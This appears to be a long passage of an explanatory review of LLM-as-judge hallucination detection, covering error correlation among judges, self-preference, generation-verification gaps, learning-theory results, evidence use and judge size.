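The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, though an operator needs labels to know which judge is best. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456, and keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the number of effective votes to 1.93.

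Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and people disagreed on many of the items. But on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 votes.

A panel can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data and estimated that together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat every individual judge. Model family also mattered more there, as errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. On the Colombian law questions, however, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. An equal vote probably helps most when no judge is much better than the others.

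Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, while the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so the exact gap is uncertain. Voting among these models could get at most 94.8% of the problems right. A detector that compares answers can still flag a problem that every model gets wrong, if their wrong answers differ.

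### Do models favour their own answers?

Early research on self-checks described a related problem, self-preference. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), GPT-4 compared its own summaries with others. It preferred its own in 59% of comparisons, preferred the other in 18%, and had no clear preference in the rest. But a judge may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, or pick it by chance when it can't tell which is better.

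*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for both explanations by taking cases where the judge's own answer was the worse of two and replacing it with another model's answer that was also worse. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, favouritism could not be the reason. On one set of open-ended requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 39.1%, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave the replacements. Across the experiments, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

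Tests of newer models give mixed results on whether judges favor their own answers. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored its own answers higher than others' and Grok 4.3 scored its own lower, but the apparent self-preference disappeared under controls. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how judges ranked their own medical answers with how outside judges ranked the same answers. All the judges showed some self-preference, and the two GPT models showed the most.

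These results may conflict less than they seem to. A model uses the same knowledge to write an answer and to judge it, so it can rank its own answer too highly even if it doesn't recognise the answer as its own. Roytburg and colleagues' method removes part of this effect when the replacement repeats the same mistake, but a comparison with outside judges does not. For hallucination detection, the distinction matters mainly when choosing a remedy, because hiding who wrote an answer may reduce favouritism but can't correct a false belief.

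### Accuracy and independence

The formula for false agreement shows why a second model can help as much as it does, even when models share many errors. The table compares five hypothetical judges, each paired with the earlier target that accepts 20% of false claims.

| Judge | False claims accepted by judge | Error correlation with target | Target's errors passed by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees with the target | 20% | 1.0 | 100% |
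| Equally accurate | 20% | 0.4 | 52% |
| Equally accurate, less correlated | 20% | 0.3 | 44% |
| More accurate | 10% | 0.4 | 34% |
| More accurate, less correlated | 10% | 0.3 | 28% |

The biggest gain comes from replacing a judge that always agrees with the target with a more independent one, even if the new judge is no more accurate. A real self-check is less extreme than the first row. Gemma, for example, passed 68% of its own wrong trivia answers. Once the judge is a different model, halving its error rate prevents more misses than reducing the correlation by another 0.1, which is about how much switching to a different model family reduced it in Gorbett and colleagues' study.

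*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports a similar pattern. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Models from the same family were not clearly more correlated than others. These findings fit two earlier results. Hamidieh and colleagues got better detection from five models of similar size than from the same number of answers by one model, which suggests that independence matters. Xiao and colleagues found that one strong judge was the best for every target model they tried, including itself, which suggests that accuracy matters too.

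*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger role for model family. It tested 21 instruction-tuned and reasoning models on nine benchmarks, having models judge solutions and measuring how much more often the accepted solutions were right than all solutions. This gain was generally largest when the judge and the solver came from different families and smallest when models checked their own solutions. Judges also accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions resembled their own. Strong models may gain less from self-checks partly because their own solutions contain fewer errors to remove than those of weaker models. Gains were also smaller for factual knowledge than for mathematics and logic, so these results probably overstate the benefit for factual hallucinations.

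Few experiments separate the two effects. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But this mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a different developer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

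An operator can compare candidate judges on a labelled sample of the target model's answers, measuring the share of wrong answers each judge passes and the share of right answers it flags. The first figure reflects both the judge's accuracy and how much its mistakes overlap with the target's, so the operator doesn't need to separate the two effects to choose a judge.

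## Why does judging an answer take ability?

A judge has to get several steps right to reach a verdict. An example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, in day-month format, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it wrote "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". Kalai's birthday is in autumn, so all three are wrong. Suppose a judge receives the question and the answer "03-07".

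| Step | What the judge must do here | What the step mainly requires |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the claim | Read "03-07" as 3 July, because the question put the day first | Language skills |
| Establish the truth | Recall the birthday, or find it in a supplied text | Stored knowledge, or reading |
| Compare the two | See that 3 July conflicts with the true date | Reasoning |
| Follow the output format | Write "No" where a program expects Yes or No | Following instructions |
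| Report doubt | State low confidence if it does not know the date | Calibration |

Only the second step requires knowing the fact. For a mathematics problem, the judge can often work out the truth by reasoning instead of recalling it.

A judge that lacks a fact should still be able to report doubt about an answer, but models don't always do this, even when they decline to answer the question themselves. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked GPT-5.4 Nano about facts with little online coverage, such as winning lottery numbers. It refused most of these questions but was less cautious when asked whether a proposed answer was correct.

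### Why is a puzzle easier to check than a birthday?

In a 4 × 4 sudoku, each row, column and 2 × 2 block must contain the numbers 1 to 4. A judge needs no knowledge beyond these rules to check a finished grid, and only has to look at 12 groups of four numbers. Finding the solution can require trying many combinations.

A judge can't confirm a birthday by applying a rule. If it works from memory, it needs the same fact that the target model needed, although partial information sometimes helps. For example, a judge that has learned only that Kalai's birthday is in autumn can reject all three of DeepSeek's answers, but it can't confirm the right date or reject a wrong date in October.

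Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this contrast into a measurable quantity, the generation-verification gap. A model writes many answers to each question, a judge scores them, and a filter removes those with low scores. Then

gap = accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all the answers

If filtering raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, the gap is 10 percentage points. The relative gap is this gap divided by the 40 points of possible improvement, or 25%. For several questions, the relative gap is the average of each question's relative gap.

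Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models that had not been trained to follow instructions. On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from filtering their own answers under almost every judging method. With some methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the model's pre-training compute. When one model judged another's answers, the gap grew with the judge's pre-training compute and shrank as the answering model got stronger, because a stronger model's errors are harder to detect.

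The next table gives results for Qwen-2 models that judged their own answers to sudoku puzzles and to Natural Questions.

| Model size | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap | Natural Questions: accuracy | Natural Questions: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.6% | 0.0 points | 13.9% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 points | 29.1% | 0.8 points |
| 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 points | 41.5% | 0.3 points |

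Filtering nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy on sudoku. The smaller models gained nothing, so even a simple check requires a certain level of reasoning ability. On the factual questions, the gap stayed below one point at every size. Song and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a model can answer a factual question only if it has learned the fact, and that judging the answer adds no information.

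A factual self-check can be useful even when the gap is near zero, because the gap compares answers to the same question. Suppose a model always gets one person's birthday right and another's wrong. Filtering can't improve its answers to either question, so the gap is zero. But a judge that gives lower scores to the answers about the second person is a good hallucination detector. This helps explain why P(True) can rank answers to trivia questions fairly well even if it can't pick the best of several answers to one question.

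### Recognising a fact without being able to recall it

Later work did find a gap on factual questions. Davidson and colleagues taught eight open-weight models invented facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained the models only on sentences that stated each fact, then tested whether the models could produce the answer, accept it when it was proposed, and reject a false one.

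All the models learned to verify facts before they could produce them. With more training, the gap usually closed. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the original answers collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly.

Commercial models showed a similar pattern on real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, but it accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Given one right score and one wrong score, it should accept the right one and reject the wrong one about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88), if the two verdicts are independent. For facts with very little coverage, the model could neither answer nor verify, and for facts with a lot of coverage it could do both. A closed-book judge is therefore most likely to be better at verifying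 than at answering when coverage is moderate.

The source of the wrong answers helps reconcile these results with those of Song and colleagues. In *Mind the Gap*, the models judged their own answers, whereas Davidson and colleagues supplied the false answers. A model usually has more trouble rejecting its own mistakes, as Kumaran and colleagues found with Gemma, so the gap on supplied answers probably overstates what a self-check can achieve.

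*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model judges other models' answers better when it can answer the question itself. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the 11 judges had F1 scores of 86% to 91% on questions they could answer and 33% to 55% on the others. F1 here combines the precision and recall of the verdict "correct".

Much of this difference came from whether the answers being judged were right. When a judge can answer a question, the target often can too, and the judges were better at accepting right answers than at rejecting wrong ones. Across the datasets, the share of answers they marked as correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. After controlling for whether the target's answer was right, Lin and colleagues found only a weak correlation between answering a question correctly and judging it correctly.

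The correlation between a model's test scores and its quality as a judge rose by an average of 0.35 when each judge used its own answer as a reference. But if that answer is wrong, a judge that follows it will reject right answers, so the method also makes the judge's verdicts depend more on its own mistakes.

### Turning a generator into a classifier

Kalai and colleagues prove a mathematical link between writing valid answers and recognising them. They consider a base model, which has learned to imitate its training text but has had no further training, and they assume that the training text contains no errors. The argument has four steps:

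1. Divide all plausible answers into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E.
2. Build a test in which half the answers come from the training text and half are errors drawn uniformly at random from E.
3. Use the model as a classifier. If it gives an answer a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, mark the answer valid. Otherwise, mark it as an error.
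4. Measure the share of the test that this classifier gets wrong, err_c, and compare it with err.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and both imply that the model generates errors. Suppose that it accepts 10% of all possible errors. Each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they have a probability above 10%, and the model writes them more than 10% of the time. Now suppose that it rejects valid answers that make up 10% of the training text. If the model's probabilities match the training text overall, it also gives about 10% of its probability to answers below the threshold. Valid answers can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must go to errors. Since each kind of mistake affects only half of the test, adding them gives a factor of 2:

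err ≥ 2 · err_c − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, corrects for miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to answers above the threshold and their share of the training text. Pre-training tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could fit its training text better by rescaling its probabilities.

A version of the theorem for questions replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of errors for any question. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so this term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If the classifier gets 20% of its test wrong, the model's error rate is at least 39.5% minus δ.

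Somebody who knows nothing about a birthday can guess right on half of a balanced yes-or-no test, but only once in 365 attempts when asked for the date. Their error rate is 50% on one task and nearly 100% on the other, even though they know equally little in both cases, so the factor of 2 doesn't mean that a judge knows twice as much as a generator.

Kalai and colleagues also link errors to rare facts. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A closed-book judge trained on similar text will probably lack many of the same facts.

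### What does the theorem imply for a prompted judge?

The inequality also limits the classifier's errors. A well-calibrated base model that rarely writes false answers must assign probabilities that separate valid answers from random errors. But this is a much weaker claim than saying that the same model can judge its own answers when prompted.

The biggest difference is that the theorem's test uses random errors, while a self-check has to catch errors that the model actually wrote. If the model gives a wrong birthday a probability of 30%, the classifier marks it valid because 30% is far above the cutoff of 1/364. A model could therefore do very well on the theorem's test and still mark nearly all of its own confident mistakes as valid.

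A prompted judge also writes a verdict instead of applying this threshold, and the verdict may not reflect the probability the judge would have assigned to the answer when generating it. Later training can change a model's calibration, and a model can avoid all errors by outputting "I don't know" often enough.

The theorem gives a minimum error rate for the generator but does not limit how good a judge can be. A generator can be much worse than its classifier, so a model may be more reliable when prompted to judge answers than when writing them, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

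### Can a detector learn from true statements alone?

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) consider whether any algorithm could learn to detect hallucinations, even with unlimited time and computing power. They represent each possible world as the set of statements that are true in it. The detector has a list of possible worlds but doesn't know which one is real. It sees the real world's true statements one at a time, possibly with repeats, and every one eventually appears. It can also check whether the model under test produces a given statement.

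After each new statement, the detector guesses whether the model ever produces a false one. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. Karbasi and colleagues prove that the detector can succeed exactly when an algorithm could work out which world is real from the same true statements. Earlier work in learning theory showed that very few collections of worlds allow this.

A small example shows what goes wrong. Number the statements 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world 1 only statement 1 is true, in world 2 only statements 1 and 2 are true, and so on, and in one further world every statement is true. The model under test produces all of them. An adversary controls the order in which the detector sees the true statements:

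1. The adversary shows statement 1 repeatedly. In world 1 the detector would never see anything else, so it must eventually guess that the model hallucinates.
2. The adversary then shows statement 2 until the detector makes the same guess, because world 2 is now possible.
3. The adversary continues in this way with every statement. All of them turn out to be true, so the model never hallucinates, but the detector has wrongly guessed that it does infinitely many times.

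A detector that always guessed "no hallucinations" would avoid this trap but fail in world 1. True statements alone can't show whether a missing statement is false or hasn't appeared yet.

In the paper's example, the possible worlds are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on. Detection is possible here, although the paper claims otherwise, because the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far will eventually show which world is real. This mistake doesn't affect the theorem.

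Labelled errors make detection possible for every list of worlds. If the detector is shown every statement, each marked true or false, it will eventually see any false one that the model produces. This guarantee is limited because the detector only looks up labels and never has to judge an unlabelled statement. The theorem also doesn't show how many labels are needed or what happens if some are wrong.

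### How far do these results apply to real judges?

The impossibility result doesn't rule out useful judges. A real judge was trained on text that includes false statements, corrections and denials, and often on labelled feedback too. Its task is also easier. The theorem requires the detector to eventually give a perfect verdict on everything the model might produce, while a real judge assesses one answer at a time and can be useful even if it makes mistakes.

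The problem with learning only from true statements still occurs in practice, however. Davidson and colleagues changed the answers to some of their invented facts and trained the models on the new versions, without stating that the old answers were wrong. The models began giving the new answers but still accepted the old ones as correct. Real updates often leave out this information too. For example, an article about a new chief executive may not say that the previous one has left the post.

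Training a model on labelled errors can improve its judging when more practice at answering does not. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained one group of Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems and another to judge equal numbers of their own right and wrong solutions. The table shows how accurately each group then judged a different model's solutions.

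| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to judge was much better for the two smaller models, but only slightly better for the largest. It also made the models about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. These gains may not carry over to factual questions, because practice at checking calculations doesn't teach a model facts such as a person's birthday.

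### How does evidence change the task?

A judge that receives a reliable biography of Kalai can look up the birthday instead of recalling it, so the task becomes reading comprehension.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an error that no amount of general knowledge would have been enough to detect. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that the passages it had retrieved did not say. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When also given the passages, it identified one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

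Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judge 1,100 claims with and without the source documents. The judges' balanced accuracies were between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini, but Opus without the documents did much worse than Gemini with them.

This comparison exaggerates the benefit of evidence for judging truth. The labels show whether a document supports each claim, and a judge that hasn't seen the document can only guess what it contains. In a more relevant test, on questions with one correct answer, Gemini's balanced accuracy was 0.645 when it saw only the question and answer, and 0.852 when it also saw a passage with the relevant facts.

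That test also has a weakness, because the judge had a balanced accuracy of about 0.79 when it saw only the answer, without the question or the passage. Kumar and colleagues suggest that seeing the question led the judge to form its own answer and reject others that differed from it. A judge often can't check an answer without the question, so the benchmark's false answers may also be recognisable by their style.

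A source helps the judge only if it is the right one for the answer. When the judge received the source for a different answer, it made 20.9 false accusations per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 without any source and 7.5 with the right one. Adding irrelevant documents to the right source did less harm, reducing the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points. The judge found almost as many errors when it received only the three sentences most similar to each claim, about 11% of the text. It found 90.8% of the errors this way, compared with 92.7% with the full text, though it made slightly more false accusations.

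A reference answer can replace a source when only one answer is correct. With the reference answer, the judge's balanced accuracy on the single-answer questions was 0.919, partly because a correct answer repeats the reference. But many summaries of an article can be correct. When the judge of news summaries was given a human-written summary as well as the article, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.618. It flagged 70% of the correct sentences, up from 31%, apparently because it treated details missing from the human summary as errors.

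The judge must also follow evidence that conflicts with what it learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines failures in which a judge's own knowledge interferes with its use of a reference answer.

Reading the source can itself be difficult. Giving the judge the source raised its balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents and from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogues.

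## How large does the judge have to be?

A larger model usually stores more facts and makes fewer reading errors, but it costs more for every answer it checks. Size matters a great deal when judges check the same factual claims from memory, but much less when each model ranks its own answers.

### The 2022 experiments

The claim that self-checks improve with size goes back to Kadavath and colleagues, who introduced P(True) in 2022. They tested four Anthropic models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, mathematics word problems, missing words in passages, and short programs. The models shared a design and training method, so this test isolates the effect of size better than most later ones, which compare models from different developers.

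The larger models judged their own answers better in almost every case. Each model was also more accurate on the answers to which it gave a P(True) above 0.5 than on its answers overall, and this difference grew with model size. The researchers took this as a sign that the ability to judge answers improves faster than the ability to write them.

Seeing several of its own answers helps a model judge whether one is right, but it has to generate more answers. If the prompt lists five attempts at naming the third US president before asking whether "James Monroe" is right, the model has to write five answers instead of one.

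In a related experiment, researchers trained the 52-billion-parameter model to predict from a question alone whether it would answer correctly. After training on trivia, its AUROC was 0.864 on new trivia questions, but only 0.624 on mathematics word problems and 0.606 on missing-word questions. Larger models generally transferred this skill to new tasks better than smaller ones.

Self-checks are hard to compare across model sizes because each model judges a different set of answers. On the hardest tasks, the small models got almost everything wrong, so they could look well calibrated by rating every answer as false. Kadavath and colleagues therefore also had models of each size judge answers from models of the other sizes. Larger judges did better regardless of which model produced the answers, and the small models' answers were easier for judges of every size to classify.

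These results show a trend within one family of models, but they don't show how large a judge has to be today. The models weren't trained to follow instructions, and they generally did best with prompts that contained 20 worked examples.

### Finding inserted errors

In HaluCheck, Qiu and colleagues had 14 models judge the same Wikipedia passages and factual answers, in English and Chinese. Each model classified each text as containing an error, containing none, or uncertain. Some texts had been altered to introduce errors, which ranged from obvious to subtle. One alteration made the Israeli music duo Red Axes Norwegian, and another changed a record's catalogue number from 20-1637 to 20-1638.

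An "uncertain" reply counts as half right. The test set is balanced, so a judge would score about 50% by guessing, by flagging everything or by always replying "uncertain". The table gives results for ten of the judges. The fourth column is calculated from the second and third, and leaves out uncertain replies. The last column covers a different task, finding errors in records of AI agents at work.

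| Judge | English text: score | "Uncertain" replies | Definite verdicts that were right | English agent records: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 16.6% | 92% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 0.9% | 82% | 72.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 8.5% | 74% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 15.8% | 75% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65.3% | 55.6% | 84% | 70.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63.5% | 15.6% | 66% | 70.6% |
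| Qwen3-235B | 61.8% | 27.1% | 66% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.1% | 18.0% | 60% | 67.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.8% | 1.6% | 55% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 0.3% | 54% | 66.6% |

On factual text, the two models with 8 billion parameters were barely better than guessing, yet they almost never expressed uncertainty. GPT-5 Mini gave no definite verdict on more than half of the texts, but when it gave one, it was right more often than GPT-5.4. The comparison favors GPT-5 Mini, which probably skipped the hardest texts. Still, a judge like this could work well as the first stage of a cascade, with a stronger judge taking the uncertain cases.

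The judges were worse at locating an error than at detecting that a text contained one. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73, GPT-5.4 scored 43 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 24 on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines how many errors a judge located with how many of the passages it marked were wrong.

Differences in knowledge probably explain much of this. Qiu and colleagues also had the 14 models write descriptions of people, places and other subjects from Chinese Wikipedia. The models that wrote more accurate descriptions were better at locating errors in Chinese text (a correlation of 0.83).

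Inserted errors may differ from natural ones, but the judges seem to rank similarly on both. The models' English accuracy on a separate set of 400 texts, drawn from benchmarks of natural hallucinations, had a correlation of 0.95 with their accuracy on HaluCheck.

HaluCheck also contains encyclopedia entries about things that don't exist. Gemini 3.1 Pro replied "uncertain" to 93% of the English ones and flagged the other 7%. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85%, but this isn't evidence of skill, because the set has no genuine entries and a judge that flagged everything would get a perfect score. Qiu and colleagues interpret the stronger models' "uncertain" replies as a sign of self-awareness. The prompt may have encouraged these replies, since its example of an "uncertain" verdict concerns an obscure novelist who also appears to be invented.

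### Errors in agent records

An agent record lists a user's request, the agent's plans, its calls to tools such as a database, and the results. In one altered record, the database returns an author's ID number as 5 and the agent reports it as 8. The judge has the whole record, so reading carefully matters more than recalling facts.

Size made less difference here. Qwen3-8B came within six points of the best model, GPT-5.4, although Llama-3.1-8B again scored close to chance. No judge scored above 72.4% in English or 64.6% in Chinese. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored exactly 50% in Chinese, apparently because it flagged every record. On average, the judges caught 84% of misread tool results and 82% of faulty tool calls, but only 73% of planning errors, where an agent acts on an unsupported assumption.

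Some of the difficulty may come from the benchmark. When people checked a sample of the altered records, they found 92% of the English alterations valid and 84% of the Chinese ones. The models' accuracy on the English records had almost no correlation (0.17) with their accuracy on natural agent errors, so these scores are a poor guide to choosing a judge for real agents.

### Can thinking, search or training replace size?

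Qiu and colleagues tried three ways to improve the smaller judges. The first was to let five Qwen3 models reason before answering, which helped them find and correct altered facts. For example, one text linked a Samsung television service to the webOS operating system. With reasoning, the model identified webOS as LG's system and Tizen as Samsung's. Reasoning can bring out such knowledge only if the model has it. On the invented entries, reasoning made the models flag more of them and express doubt less often.

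Web search generally helped more than reasoning. Weaker models gained the most, but some still did worse with search than the top models did without it. The search results were sometimes incomplete or irrelevant, and a weak model may not notice this or may misuse good results.

The third was fine-tuning Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on 5,000 examples per task, which improved their scores on new HaluCheck examples. On other benchmarks, the trained models improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and agent records. They had probably learned in part to recognise how HaluCheck's alterations were typically made.

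### Checking invented code

Code allows a closer look at which errors a stronger judge catches, because running a program can prove that an error is real. In *DELULU*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) made 1,951 pairs from 950 gaps in real programs. Each pair contained the original code for a gap and a version with an invented element. The original had to run, and the altered version had to fail with the expected error. Eight judges accepted or rejected each version separately. A judge that guessed at random would be right about both versions in a pair 25% of the time.

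| Judge | Original code accepted | Invented code rejected | Both right | Both right: imports | Both right: undefined variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.1% | 71.6% | 52.3% | 48.7% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 86.9% | 80.3% | 67.7% | 56.9% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89.4% | 84.9% | 74.8% | 69.2% | 83.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 83.6% | 77.9% | 65.6% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 86.5% | 82.8% | 67.9% | 94.6% |
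| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.8% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 80.3% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 96.9% | 91.2% | 88.2% | 75.4% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.2% | 93.8% | 92.1% | 83.4% | 98.1% |

The developers don't publish these models' sizes, but models sold as small did worst. Balanced accuracy ranged from 75% for GPT-4o-mini to 96% for Claude Opus 4.5.

A judge can find an undefined variable, a name the program uses but never creates, by reading the code. To reject an invented import, it has to know that the library contains no such module. Undefined variables were the easiest of the four kinds of error for every judge, and imports were the hardest for five of the eight, including the best judge. GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.4-mini by 11.5 points on undefined variables but was slightly worse on imports. A higher-tier model therefore doesn't guarantee better knowledge of the facts an operator cares about.

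These scores are probably lower than the judges would get on ordinary code, because Erfanian and colleagues kept only examples that had caused trouble for a panel of four judges. Three of those judges were GPT models, including GPT-5.2-Codex itself, so the selection may also have disadvantaged the GPT judges relative to the Claude ones.

### Following the output format

A small judge can also fail because a program can't read its verdict. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested 37 models on eight tasks. Most tasks concerned harmful content, and only one, with 68 examples, involved judging whether an answer was true according to a reference. The results are therefore better evidence about the practical side of judging than about detecting hallucinations.

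The judges had to give a verdict and an explanation in JSON, a format that programs can read. The researchers dropped any model that failed to do this in more than 10% of 15 trial cases. This removed seven models, nearly all with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Of the remaining models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, only Qwen2.5-7B met the researchers' minimum scores for correct verdicts.

Most of the 12 models on the final shortlist produced the right format about 99% of the time. The main exception was when the longest prompt, which included worked examples, was paired with the most complicated task, in which each case had two questions and two answers. Several open models with up to 32 billion parameters then got the format right only 74% to 85% of the time. That task had only 34 cases, so each of these models failed on five to nine of them.

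The longer prompts raised the accuracy of most models with at least 32 billion parameters, but most smaller ones did better with simpler instructions. Up to 98% of the explanations by GPT-4o and QwQ-32B were of high quality, compared with 80% to 86% for Qwen2.5-7B, which sometimes gave a reason that didn't fit its verdict. Nearly every judge did worse when asked to review its own verdict, and two of the smallest shortlisted models declined the most.

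An operator who runs an open model can avoid most formatting failures by comparing the probabilities the judge assigns to "true" and "false", as P(True) does, instead of having it write JSON.

### Ranking one's own answers

The case against large judges comes from experiments where models judge their own answers. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) compares five models on TruthfulQA, MMLU and MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions. The table shows each model's accuracy and the AUROC of its P(True).

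| Model | TruthfulQA: accuracy | TruthfulQA: AUROC | MMLU: accuracy | MMLU: AUROC | MedMCQA: accuracy | MedMCQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.708 | 55.8% | 0.622 | 42.2% | 0.639 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.0% | 0.509 | 60.0% | 0.506 | 40.1% | 0.500 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.7% | 0.731 | 48.1% | 0.663 | 30.9% | 0.675 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 0.712 | 38.5% | 0.668 | 19.1% | 0.669 |
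| Ministral-3-3B | 36.5% | 0.572 | 34.9% | 0.669 | 20.2% | 0.652 |

Accuracy generally fell as models got smaller, but AUROC did not. On the medical questions, Ministral-3-3B was right half as often as GPT-4.1 but slightly better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Kapikiran and colleagues base their main comparison on the best of nine scoring methods for each model and dataset. The resulting AUROCs range from 0.62 to 0.74 and show no trend with model size. Choosing the best method after seeing the results inflates every model's score, and in 6 of the 15 cases the best method was the log-probability of the answer, which is not a self-check. P(True) alone supports the same conclusion about size, though it performs poorly for Ministral on TruthfulQA and for GPT-OSS-120B on every dataset.

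GPT-OSS-120B's failure may be due more to the method than to the model. It normally reasons before it answers, while P(True) uses only the probabilities of a one-letter verdict. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) instead uses signs of hedging and checking in a model's written reasoning. On a different set of questions, this method had an AUROC of 0.841 with GPT-OSS-120B and 0.775 with Qwen3-4B. The larger model scored only 0.066 higher, despite being 30 times as large.

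Other experiments find little benefit from size above a certain minimum. In *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters performed close to chance when judging its own answers. For models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the AUROC was mostly between 0.73 and 0.83 and did not rise steadily with size. The largest model scored 0.81 on science questions but 0.67 on a second test. Phalod also found no simple link between size and performance across model families, although the larger of two Qwen models did better.

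*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) also found no clear order by size. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.919 for GPT-5, 0.873 for GPT-4.1-nano, 0.786 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.644 for GPT-5-nano. Each model answered only 108 questions, and GPT-5.5 got all of them right, so its AUROC could not be calculated. As models improve, tests need more or harder questions to produce enough errors to measure AUROC.

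### Why both results can hold

To rank its own answers, a model only has to detect which ones are unreliable, but judging a fixed set of claims requires knowledge of whether they are true.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong and doubtful | 30 | 10 |
| Wrong and confident | 30 | 10 |

Each model flags half of its wrong answers and none of its right ones. A random wrong answer therefore has a 50% chance of ranking as riskier than a random right answer and a 50% chance of tying with it. AUROC counts a tie as half, so both models score 0.75.

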